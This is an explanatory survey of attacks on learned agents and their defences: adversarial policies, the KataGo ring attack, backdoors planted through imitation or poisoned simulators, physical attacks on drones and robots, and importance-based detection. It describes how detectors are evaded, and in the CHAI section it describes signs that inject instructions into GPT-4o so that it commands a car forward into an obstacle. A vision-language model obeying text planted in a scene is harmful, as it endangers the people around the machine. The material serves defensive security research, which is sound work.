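In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents in four simulated two-player robot games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and another humanoid tries to block it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The other two are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots called Ants. Each player observes its own body and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims were ready-made agents trained by self-play, in this case against older versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps.

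The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its weights. As in the learned observation attacks, the victim's policy was fixed, so the attacker could train an opponent against it with PPO. The opponent received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. Training the opponent took about eight hours on four processor cores and used 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent as many as the victim's training.

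In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In humanoid sumo, where a player that falls loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary beat the other two less often than normal opponents did.

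Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1 percent of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so strange behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's wins. To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim by replacing the opponent's position in its observation with a fixed, typical value. In You Shall Not Pass, the blinded runner beat the adversary in 99 percent of games but did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. The adversary therefore won through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

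The attack was much less effective in Ant sumo, where the opponent's position consists of 15 numbers instead of 24. The researchers take this as evidence that larger observations make an agent easier to attack, but the comparison is weak because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

The researchers also recorded the victim's activations, the outputs of the neurons inside its network. They fitted a statistical model to activations from 20,000 time steps against one normal opponent, then used it to estimate how likely the activations against other opponents were. Activations against the adversary were the least likely, slightly less so than those against an opponent moving at random. This suggests that activations could help detect adversaries, but in humanoid sumo, unfamiliar normal opponents also produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's. An alarm based on one opponent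 might therefore go off whenever the agent met a new one.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 percent. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, while one that trained against both lost to the normal blocker about ten percentage points more often than before. When the researchers repeated the attack on these retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. This time they lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which suggests that the training had made it somewhat harder to confuse but had left it vulnerable to attack.

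### Rings of stones

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weakness might have come from poor play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It combines a neural network trained by self-play with a tree search that explores possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

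The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

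Training a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also worked against KataGo without the rule, winning 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, often until one move before it loses the ring.

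The adversary plays poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then beat a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with ordinary play in July 2026, Shin received a two-stone head start, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports.

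### Defences that last until the next adversary

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even against a KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

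In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would last. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on ring positions for longer. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. They built a third Go program on a vision transformer to check whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research.

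| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
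| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It plays as if it could then capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning once the defended KataGo searched more deeply. But each defence worked mainly against the attacks used in its training. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them, differences that hardly matter to a human player. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so collecting enough attacks to cover every variation would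 take a lot of computing.

The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to correct them. Their newest target dates from May 2024, so their results do not cover KataGo's later networks.

### How a backdoor gets into a policy

Training an agent is expensive, and many developers start from a policy that someone else has trained. Whoever trained it could have hidden a backdoor in it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, describe the result as two policies in one network:

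policy(s) = failing policy(s) if the trigger has occurred, and winning policy(s) otherwise.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent that plays from images by pasting a small patch into some of the training frames and rewarding a harmful action whenever the patch is visible. Through ordinary training, the agent learns to take that action when it sees the patch. BackdooRL, an attack on agents in two-player robot games, uses the opponent's movements as the trigger. The attacker trains one policy to win and another to fail as fast as possible, then trains a single network to imitate both. The network copies the failing policy after the opponent makes a certain sequence of movements, and the winning policy the rest of the time. Guo and colleagues used a default trigger length of 25 actions and included the trigger in at least 20 percent of the training examples.

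Normal testing misses a backdoor because the attacker picks a trigger that is unlikely to come up during the test. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoored Pong agent whose average score was 1.00 on normal frames and 0.03 on frames with the trigger.

A trigger can be something that looks harmless, such as an everyday object in view of the camera, a printed sign or a way of moving, as long as the agent rarely encounters it by accident. An attacker who uses such a trigger doesn't need to tamper with the agent's data after training.

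Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can have backdoors too. *DropVLA* (2025) describes an attack on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The attacker poisons a small share of the examples used to adapt the model, and a visual trigger then makes the robot open its gripper at the wrong moment. These models learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so *DropVLA* is only indirect evidence about the agents discussed here. It is still more relevant than this difference suggests, because BackdooRL also plants its backdoor through imitation.

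### Searching for the trigger

PolicyCleanse searches for a backdoor much as Gleave and colleagues searched for an adversarial policy. The defender trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. The opponent acts for 10 steps in the humanoid games, or 40 in the Ant game, and then stands still for 50 steps because an agent takes a while to fail after a trigger. If the suspect humanoid falls during the pause, or the suspect Ant's total reward is abnormally low, the defender counts the opponent's movements as a trigger. The search needs a simulator but not the agent's weights or training data.

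Guo and colleagues ran their trigger search on 50 agents with backdoors and 50 without for each game and type of robot, starting from many random points. They classified an agent as infected if any search found a trigger, and they classified every agent correctly. In several games, the triggers they found looked similar to the planted ones and caused similar failures.

The search found nothing in the normal agents, which is surprising because adversarial policies beat such agents easily. The likely reason is that PolicyCleanse looks for a short sequence after which the agent collapses by itself, while an adversarial policy can keep manipulating its victim throughout the game.

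An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the agent fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues built such an attack, and it escaped detection in all four games they tried. But it was at least 19.6 percent less effective than the original attack, and the agents took 14 to 59 percent more steps to fail. The researchers conclude that attackers would have little incentive to use it, but concede that a better attack might evade detection without these drawbacks.

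Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, the technique that KataGo uses to choose its moves. It tries sequences of opponent actions in a simulator and concentrates on those that reduce the agent's reward the most. The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes, across 500 random starting points. Two of the tasks are races between robots, and the other three take place in a simulated mobile phone network.

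| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in agents without a backdoor. In the Ant race, PolicyCleanse did barely better than random actions. Even PolicyCleanse's 12.1 percent success rate in the last row can be useful, because finding one trigger is enough to expose an agent. If each search independently had that chance of success, 20 searches would find a trigger about 92 percent of the time. Much of Plan2Cleanse's advantage is therefore speed. In the humanoid race, it found a trigger in an average of 46 simulated steps, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

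Plan2Cleanse can also defend the agent while it is running. When an opponent's action comes close to a known trigger, it simulates alternatives to the agent's planned action and picks the best. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7 to 53.3 percent. An agent without a backdoor won only 47.0 percent, so some of the gain must come from the extra planning rather than from removing the backdoor. In the Ant race, PolicyCleanse's retraining method worked better, with a win rate of 40.3 percent against 31.3 for Plan2Cleanse. Each intervention takes 2,000 simulated steps in the races but only 50 in the phone network, where it took about 26 milliseconds.

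Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers. The search also depends on how the defender defines failure. A backdoor that made a drone fly a slightly longer route over a particular building might barely reduce its reward, and the search would find it only if the defender had counted such detours as failures.

### What input importance could reveal

A program that checks observations for tampering cannot detect a hostile opponent or a physical trigger, because nobody has tampered with the observations. Any abnormality would be in how the agent uses them, and importance values describe that use.

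Detection looks most promising when the trigger is visible at the moment it works. Suppose the toy drone, which turns right when its score is positive, has a fifth input with a weight of −10 that is 0 in normal flight. With a baseline of 0, this input's SHAP value is 0 on every normal flight. When the trigger raises the input to 0.1, its SHAP value becomes −1, the score falls from 0.15 to −0.85, and the drone turns left. An alarm would register a large contribution from an input that had never contributed before. The gradient would reveal this backdoor even without the trigger, because the weight is always −10. In a deep network, however, the backdoor may sit behind a neuron that outputs zero until the trigger appears, in which case the gradient is also zero until then.

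A trigger that consists of a sequence of movements is harder to detect. The backdoored agents of Guo and colleagues have memory, so they can fail because of something they observed many steps earlier. When they fail, the current observation and its importance values may both be ordinary. An alarm would have to trace each decision back through earlier observations, which takes more computation.

Importance values alone may not reveal a hostile opponent. The blinding test shows that the opponent's position misled the runner, so that input may well have had unusual importance values. But the opponent's position also matters in normal play, so a high value would not prove an attack. In Go, Wang and colleagues found that a single stone completing a ring strongly changed a few groups of neurons deep in KataGo's network, so the ring leaves a trace. But KataGo still expects to win, and the importance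 values of the ring's stones could resemble those of a strong group.

Direct tests of these ideas are hard to find. The studies of robot games and Go recorded activations, not input importance, and Hickling and colleagues tested their importance-based alarm on altered observations. SHINE, a defence from 2024, is a closer precedent for triggers. It uses explanations of an agent's decisions to locate a trigger patch, then retrains the agent to ignore it. Chen and colleagues ran SHINE's official code on Atari games and exchanged emails with its first author, but could not match the published performance.

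## The threat to drones, robots and cars

Most of the systems attacked so far have been game-playing programs and simulated robots. A real machine is harder to reach and usually contains much more than a learned policy. A drone that films its owner, for example, may use a neural network to find the person in the image and ordinary code to steer. Researchers have crashed such drones, misled a small robot car and toppled a walking robot, but only some of these attacks fooled a policy trained with reinforcement learning. An alarm that monitors the policy may therefore miss a failure in another component.

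### Where learned policies are in use

*ASGARD* (2026), a study on protecting drones, describes learned policies as a leading approach to robot control that is replacing hand-tuned controllers. Developers usually train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to the robot. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) describes quadcopter policies trained this way, using PPO and more than 600 reference flight paths. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that deep reinforcement learning had reached champion level in drone racing.

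Walking robots use such policies too. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a neural network controller contributed to team CERBERUS's success in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in real underground environments. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test of a trained falling policy on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. When a researcher pushed the robot over, it braced itself against the ground.

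By contrast, the driving systems attacked in the studies below rely mainly on depth estimates from cameras or on models that interpret the scene in words, so these attacks provide little evidence about policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Routes of attack

An attacker can reach a machine in operation through its data link, its sensors or the scene around it. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) studied the data link. Its simulated drone receives the position and speed of the nearest moving obstacle over ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position, so a false broadcast becomes part of the policy's observation. Blocking a link can also be enough to cause a failure. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained an attacker to choose when to jam a simulated quadcopter. The attacker succeeded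 in every condition tested and needed 0.47 to 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds for jamming at regular intervals.

Attacks on the sensor can be crude. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratching one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera, which estimates depth by comparing two images. Within the resulting streak of light, the camera reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. *DoubleStar* (2021) achieved a similar effect from a distance by shining two lights at a stereo camera. Depending on how the beams fell, the camera reported a nonexistent obstacle or missed a real one.

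An attacker can alter the scene just by putting something in the camera's view, without touching the machine or using radio equipment. The best-known physical demonstrations work this way.

### An umbrella that draws in drones

Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked this function with a printed umbrella. In the usual design, a neural network called a tracker draws a box around the person in each video frame. Separate code flies the drone forward when the box shrinks and backward when it grows, to keep its distance constant. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracker draw the box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had walked away. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so a box half as wide as it should be makes the drone approach to about half its normal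 distance.

With a simple pattern, the drone stops approaching once the box regains its original size. The researchers therefore designed patterns that make the tracker pick out smaller and smaller details as the drone approaches. They first tested the umbrellas on four trackers whose weights they knew. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box reached its original size. The researchers tried the improved patterns on two of the trackers. From starting distances of 6 to 12 metres, these patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the simple patterns never did.

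Xie and colleagues then bought three consumer drones, whose tracking software they did not know, and flew each one ten times. A net gun has a range of 9 metres, and they assumed a range of 6 metres for the light attack in *DoubleStar*.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
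| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

The researchers also captured a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, and they informed the manufacturers before publishing. The demonstrations show that the weakness exists in products on sale, but ten flights are too few to establish how reliable the attack is. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it had a simple pattern that happens to resemble a standing person.

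The tracker, a perception network, failed. The distance control worked as designed, and the attack does not depend on a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

Xie and colleagues tested FlyTrap on recorded video against PercepGuard, a detector that checks whether the box moves and changes as a pedestrian's would. PercepGuard flagged the original attack 60.7 percent of the time on average. After the researchers adapted the attack to keep the box's behaviour plausible, the figure fell to 2.8 percent. Another detector, VOGUES, still flagged 52.4 percent of the adapted attacks, but it also flagged an ordinary umbrella 66.3 percent of the time.

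### Signs that give orders

Some experimental robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and written instructions and answers in text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses signs to change the model's answer, since the model also reads text in the scene. The attacker can query the model but does not know its weights. A search program first looks for words that change the answer, then adjusts the sign's colours, size and position. It tests each candidate on several images so that the sign works from more than one viewpoint.

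The signs made GPT-4o give the attacker's chosen answer for 72.8 percent of images in a drone landing task, 81.8 percent in a driving task and 92.0 percent in a task where a drone searches for a particular car. The rates were almost the same on images that the search had not used. In a flight simulator, the drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the other one. It then chose the roof with debris in 92 percent of runs.

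In a physical test, the researchers placed one small robot car in front of another, so that the correct command was to stop. They printed signs with instructions to proceed and photographed the scene in varying light and from varying positions. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8 percent of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5 percent when it stood to the side, compared with 4.3 percent without a sign. For InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, the rates were 54.3 and 42.1 percent, compared with 17.4 percent without one. These rates are based on responses to photographs, so they only indirectly indicate how often a moving car would crash.

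The language model failed here even though it had the relevant information. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. The sign's wording mattered more than its visual design. In the landing task, a well-designed sign with poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3 percent of the time, while a plain black-and-white sign with well-chosen words succeeded 25.5 percent of the time.

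Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, judges that the attack may not yet be a danger to existing self-driving cars but could become one as manufacturers rely more on such models.

### Stripes and false depth

A stereo camera finds the same point in its left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The depth follows from

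depth = focal length × distance between the cameras ÷ shift.

If two cameras with a focal length of 700 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 21 pixels between their images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 7 pixels, a shift of 14 or 28 pixels matches the images just as well, and the computed distance may be 15 or 7.5 metres instead of 10.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of the car close enough to trigger automatic braking, though it was actually farther away. The announcement gives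 no success rates. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

A repeated pattern does not always fool depth estimation, especially when it covers only a small area. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) placed a patch with a simple repeated pattern 7 metres away, and its depth was estimated at 7.1 metres. A more carefully structured patch fooled an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole simulated car with a pattern that made it blend into the background in the depth image. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, normally slowed down behind the car and changed lanes, but when the car had the pattern, Apollo kept its speed and hit it from behind.

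In all these cases, the depth estimate failed rather than a learned policy. But for a policy that flies by depth images, like that of Hickling and colleagues, a false depth estimate is an observation attack that requires no access to the software. It would also be hard to detect with an alarm based on input importance. If the depth image shows a wall that isn't there, the policy may turn away just as it would from a real wall, and the importance values may look normal.

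### Toppling a walking robot

Shi and colleagues used a real four-legged robot, ANYmal, to test a policy trained with reinforcement learning that had been used in the DARPA challenge. The policy's observation consists of 341 numbers, including the direction of gravity, the state of the joints, 208 samples of the ground's height, and the operator's speed and turn commands.

The researchers trained a second network with PPO to make the robot fall. Every 0.02 seconds, this attacker could alter the operator's commands within 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second, and shift the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees. No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one step. The researchers meant these limits to be realistic; even on a flat indoor floor, the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees.

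The attack worked on flat ground, both in simulation and on the real robot, which the researchers stopped just before it hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed on its feet in both settings. This match between simulation and reality is the most valuable part of the result because it suggests that weaknesses found in simulation also exist in real robots. The researchers don't give a success rate over repeated runs on the hardware.

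The threat to a robot in the field depends on what an attacker can control. In simulation, Shi and colleagues also tried applying small forces to the robot's feet. False commands, false orientation and forces each failed alone, but any two together made the robot fall. Repeating the attack on the real robot would therefore require control of both the commands and the orientation estimate at every step, and someone with that much access could probably do damage in simpler ways. The result matters more for safety than for security, because an unlucky combination of ordinary errors could also make the robot fall.

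Such combinations are hard to find by ordinary testing. On a simpler walking policy in simulation, four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker using pushes of the same strength made the robot fall every time. The researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for a learned attacker working under similar restrictions.

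The attacker's reward also mattered. The learned observation attacks on simulated robots used the negative of the victim's reward, but when Shi and colleagues used it, the robot walked poorly rather than falling. They instead penalized the attacker for every step the robot remained standing and rewarded it for tilting, shaking and overloading the robot.

They then trained the robot's policy further, with a 5 percent chance of meeting the attacker instead of random disturbances. New attackers could not topple the improved robot even with orientation errors of 5 degrees, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. This is more encouraging than the result in Go, where new adversaries kept finding ways to win. But the researchers cannot guarantee that they found every weakness, and they did not attack the 208 height samples, the largest part of the observation. Their method also worked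 against a conventional controller for another simulated robot, so the problem is not confined to neural networks.

### Backdoors on real robots

Two studies from 2026 triggered backdoors in reinforcement-learned policies on TurtleBots, small wheeled robots common in research.

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. Their robot steers by a camera and by LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The patch changes the camera image but not the LiDAR readings, which vary from run to run. A policy that learned the trigger with one set of readings may not react to it when the readings differ. They therefore trained the policy with many variants of the patch, inserted only at the 5 percent of steps that mattered most for learning. The table shows how often the real robot reached its goal without the patch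 and how often it obeyed the backdoor with the patch present. The earlier methods, TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets, could alter the same share of training data.

| Backdoor | PPO, goal reached | PPO, attack worked | TRPO, goal reached | TRPO, attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
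| New method | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The new method lowered the robot's normal performance by only two or three percentage points, which a buyer would hardly notice. Depending on the backdoor, the robot turned, stopped or drove straight into an obstacle.

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker supplies the simulator in which the victim trains an agent. The attacker can neither observe nor change the rewards. The simulator sometimes adds the trigger to the agent's observation. If the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulator continues as if the agent had acted normally. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps, which usually lowers the return. The agent therefore learns to take the chosen action whenever the trigger appears. The researchers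 trained a TurtleBot to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. When the trigger appeared on the real course, the TurtleBot accelerated and crashed.

Robot arms are also vulnerable. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) altered five of about 50 training episodes and used common workplace objects as triggers. On one arm, the backdoor worked in up to ten out of ten trials. The small training set suggests that the arm learned from demonstrations rather than by trial and error.

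### What the physical world changes

An attacker who alters pixels inside the software controls exactly what reaches the network, but one who prints a pattern can't fully predict the angle and distance at which a camera will capture it. When Burbano and colleagues designed a landing sign for each image, it worked on 84.4 percent of those images but only 48.4 percent of new ones. Signs designed for several images at once were slightly less effective on the original images but worked on about 71 percent of new ones. FlyTrap's average score on recorded video fell from 53.6 to 34.0 percent when both the person and the place were new. Xie and colleagues also consider the projectors used in earlier attacks on trackers impractical outdoors in daylight.

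Additional sensors can also help the defender. Ismail notes that if someone covers a stop sign, a self-driving car will still sense cross traffic and brake. But a second sensor helps only if it provides an independent check. The stereo camera failed with only one lens scratched, because the depth calculation needs both images.

As a drone approaches the umbrella, the pattern grows in the image, which can help or hinder the attack. An attack that worked at 12 metres may stop working at 6, but the camera also picks up finer detail in the pattern as the drone gets closer, which the improved umbrellas exploit. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks the state of its tracking in ways the lighter drones don't, which could explain why it never crashed.

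When a physical attack works, the victim has little time to recover. In one recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. At the combined speed of about 5.6 metres per second, it would cover its starting distance of 12 metres in just over two seconds. A robot that falls may be broken, unlike an Atari agent, which can lose a point and win the next one. Even a cautious reaction can be dangerous. Rampazzi warns that a car that brakes hard for a false obstacle endangers the vehicles behind it.

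### The record of real attacks

None of these studies reports a malicious attack on a reinforcement-learned policy outside research. The FlyTrap flights came closest because researchers attacked commercial products, but those attacks fooled the tracker, not a reinforcement-learned policy. The tests on reinforcement-learned policies all used the researchers' own robots.

This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A robot that falls because of a false orientation estimate looks much like one that has slipped. Burbano and colleagues point out that an attacker could show a sign on a removable display and delete the message afterwards. Without a recording of the machine's sensor inputs and actions, investigators could easily mistake an attack for a malfunction.

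## The case for detecting attacks by input importance

A recording of a drone's inputs can help investigators after a crash, but an alarm during the flight might prevent one. Supporters of importance-based alarms argue that an attack changes which inputs influence the agent's action, even though the action itself can look ordinary. For example, if a drone turns left because of faint noise spread across the depth image, rather than a column on the right, the importance values should differ from those of other left turns. A detector that has learned the usual pattern could then raise the alarm before the drone hits anything.

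### Signatures in image classifiers

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) tested this idea on image classifiers. It built on a theory by Ilyas and colleagues about why tiny perturbations work. Classifiers rely partly on robust features, such as a car's wheels and windows, which remain recognizable when the pixels change slightly. They also rely on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that people don't notice. These patterns help predict the class, but a small change to the pixels can create or erase them. An attacker who can make only small changes therefore works mainly through non-robust features, so the classifier's decision on an attacked image should depend on them more than usual.

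Fidel and colleagues used DeepSHAP to calculate the importance of neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer, rather than the importance of pixels. These neurons respond to larger features of the image. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the layer has 64 neurons. Each neuron gets one SHAP value per class, so each image has 640 values, which the researchers call its signature.

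In one example, a PGD attack made the classifier label a photograph of a car as a cat. When the researchers drew the signatures of normal cars as grids, five rows stood out. The attacked car's signature kept only two of these rows and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. The researchers speculate that the two remaining rows may correspond to robust features of cars.

They then generated thousands of attacked images using various methods and trained a small neural network to distinguish their signatures from those of normal images. The detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

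A defender can't know which attack will come, so the researchers also tested the detector on attacks it hadn't been trained on, leaving out one type at a time. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. This is the study's most encouraging result, but averages can hide poor results. Hickling and colleagues cite detection rates from 12.6 to 100 percent for the individual attacks and data sets, with most above 90.

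Two features of the experiment made detection easier than it would be on a drone. Fidel and colleagues kept only attacks that had changed the classifier's answer, so the detector never had to judge a failed attack. Their images also came in ten classes, each with its own typical signature, so a signature that mixed car and cat stood out. A drone's rate of turn, by contrast, varies continuously, and its normal importance values change with every obstacle. The researchers also left for future work the question of attackers who know about the detector.

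### What the sum rule guarantees

The four-input toy drone shows how far the argument holds. FGSM reversed the drone's turn by changing every input by 0.04. The table gives the SHAP values before and after the attack, with a baseline of zero.

| Input | Normal value | Attacked value | Normal SHAP value | Attacked SHAP value | Change in SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
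| 2 | 0.4 | 0.44 | −0.4 | −0.44 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Sum | | | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

SHAP values add up to the output minus a fixed baseline output, so any attack that changes the agent's output must change at least one of them. This isn't true of gradients. For example, the toy drone's gradient never changes, so a detector that used only the gradient would miss every attack.

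But the sum also changes whenever the drone turns for a good reason. Suppose the drone flew to a place where the true observation was (0.26, 0.44, 0.16, 0.14). Its SHAP values would be exactly those of the attacked drone, but turning left would be correct. No single value looks suspicious either. A detector would have to treat 0.52 as abnormal for the first input and 0.6 as normal, although the value must vary far more than that over an ordinary flight.

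The same problem arises in systems more complex than the toy drone. Importance values are calculated from the observation and the network, and the network doesn't change during the flight, so they contain no information about an attack that the observation lacks. Any detector that uses them relies on the false observation being one that the real world rarely produces. A good enough detector could find the same attack in the observation itself, so importance values can only make the abnormality easier to detect.

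There are reasons to think attacks are easier to detect from SHAP values than from the observation itself. All four inputs of the toy drone changed by the same amount, but their SHAP values changed in proportion to their influence on the turn. Suppose the drone had a fifth input for the brightness of the sky, with a weight of zero. A detector trained on observations would have to learn to ignore this input's large but harmless changes, whereas its SHAP value would always be zero. A real depth image contains many values that hardly affect the turn, and their importance values are small.

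The attack also leaves a pattern, because FGSM moves every input in the direction that helps the attacker. All four SHAP values in the table moved towards a left turn. If each had moved up or down at random, they would all have moved the same way one time in eight, and with thousands of inputs this would almost never happen. The contrast is weaker in practice because real scenes don't change at random, and neighbouring pixels change together when an obstacle comes closer. A detector also can't compare an observation with its unaltered original, but it can compare it with the observations just before, which is a reason to let it follow the importance values over several time steps.

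### The drone study

Hickling and colleagues tested the idea on their depth-image drone. They flew it in AirSim, a simulator built on a video game engine, and converted simulated LiDAR readings into depth images. The attacker used BIM with 20 steps and an ε of 1. Here ε is the size of each step, and the published formula has no limit on the total change, so a pixel's value could change by up to 20 units.

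The researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's command by 33 percent. Taking larger steps, or more of them, raised the success rate, but never above 61.1 percent. The effect depended on the drone's distance from an obstacle. The attack changed the rate of turn by 21 to 26 degrees per second at three metres and by about 53 at two metres. It had no effect at one metre, apparently because the obstacle filled the whole image and small changes could not outweigh it.

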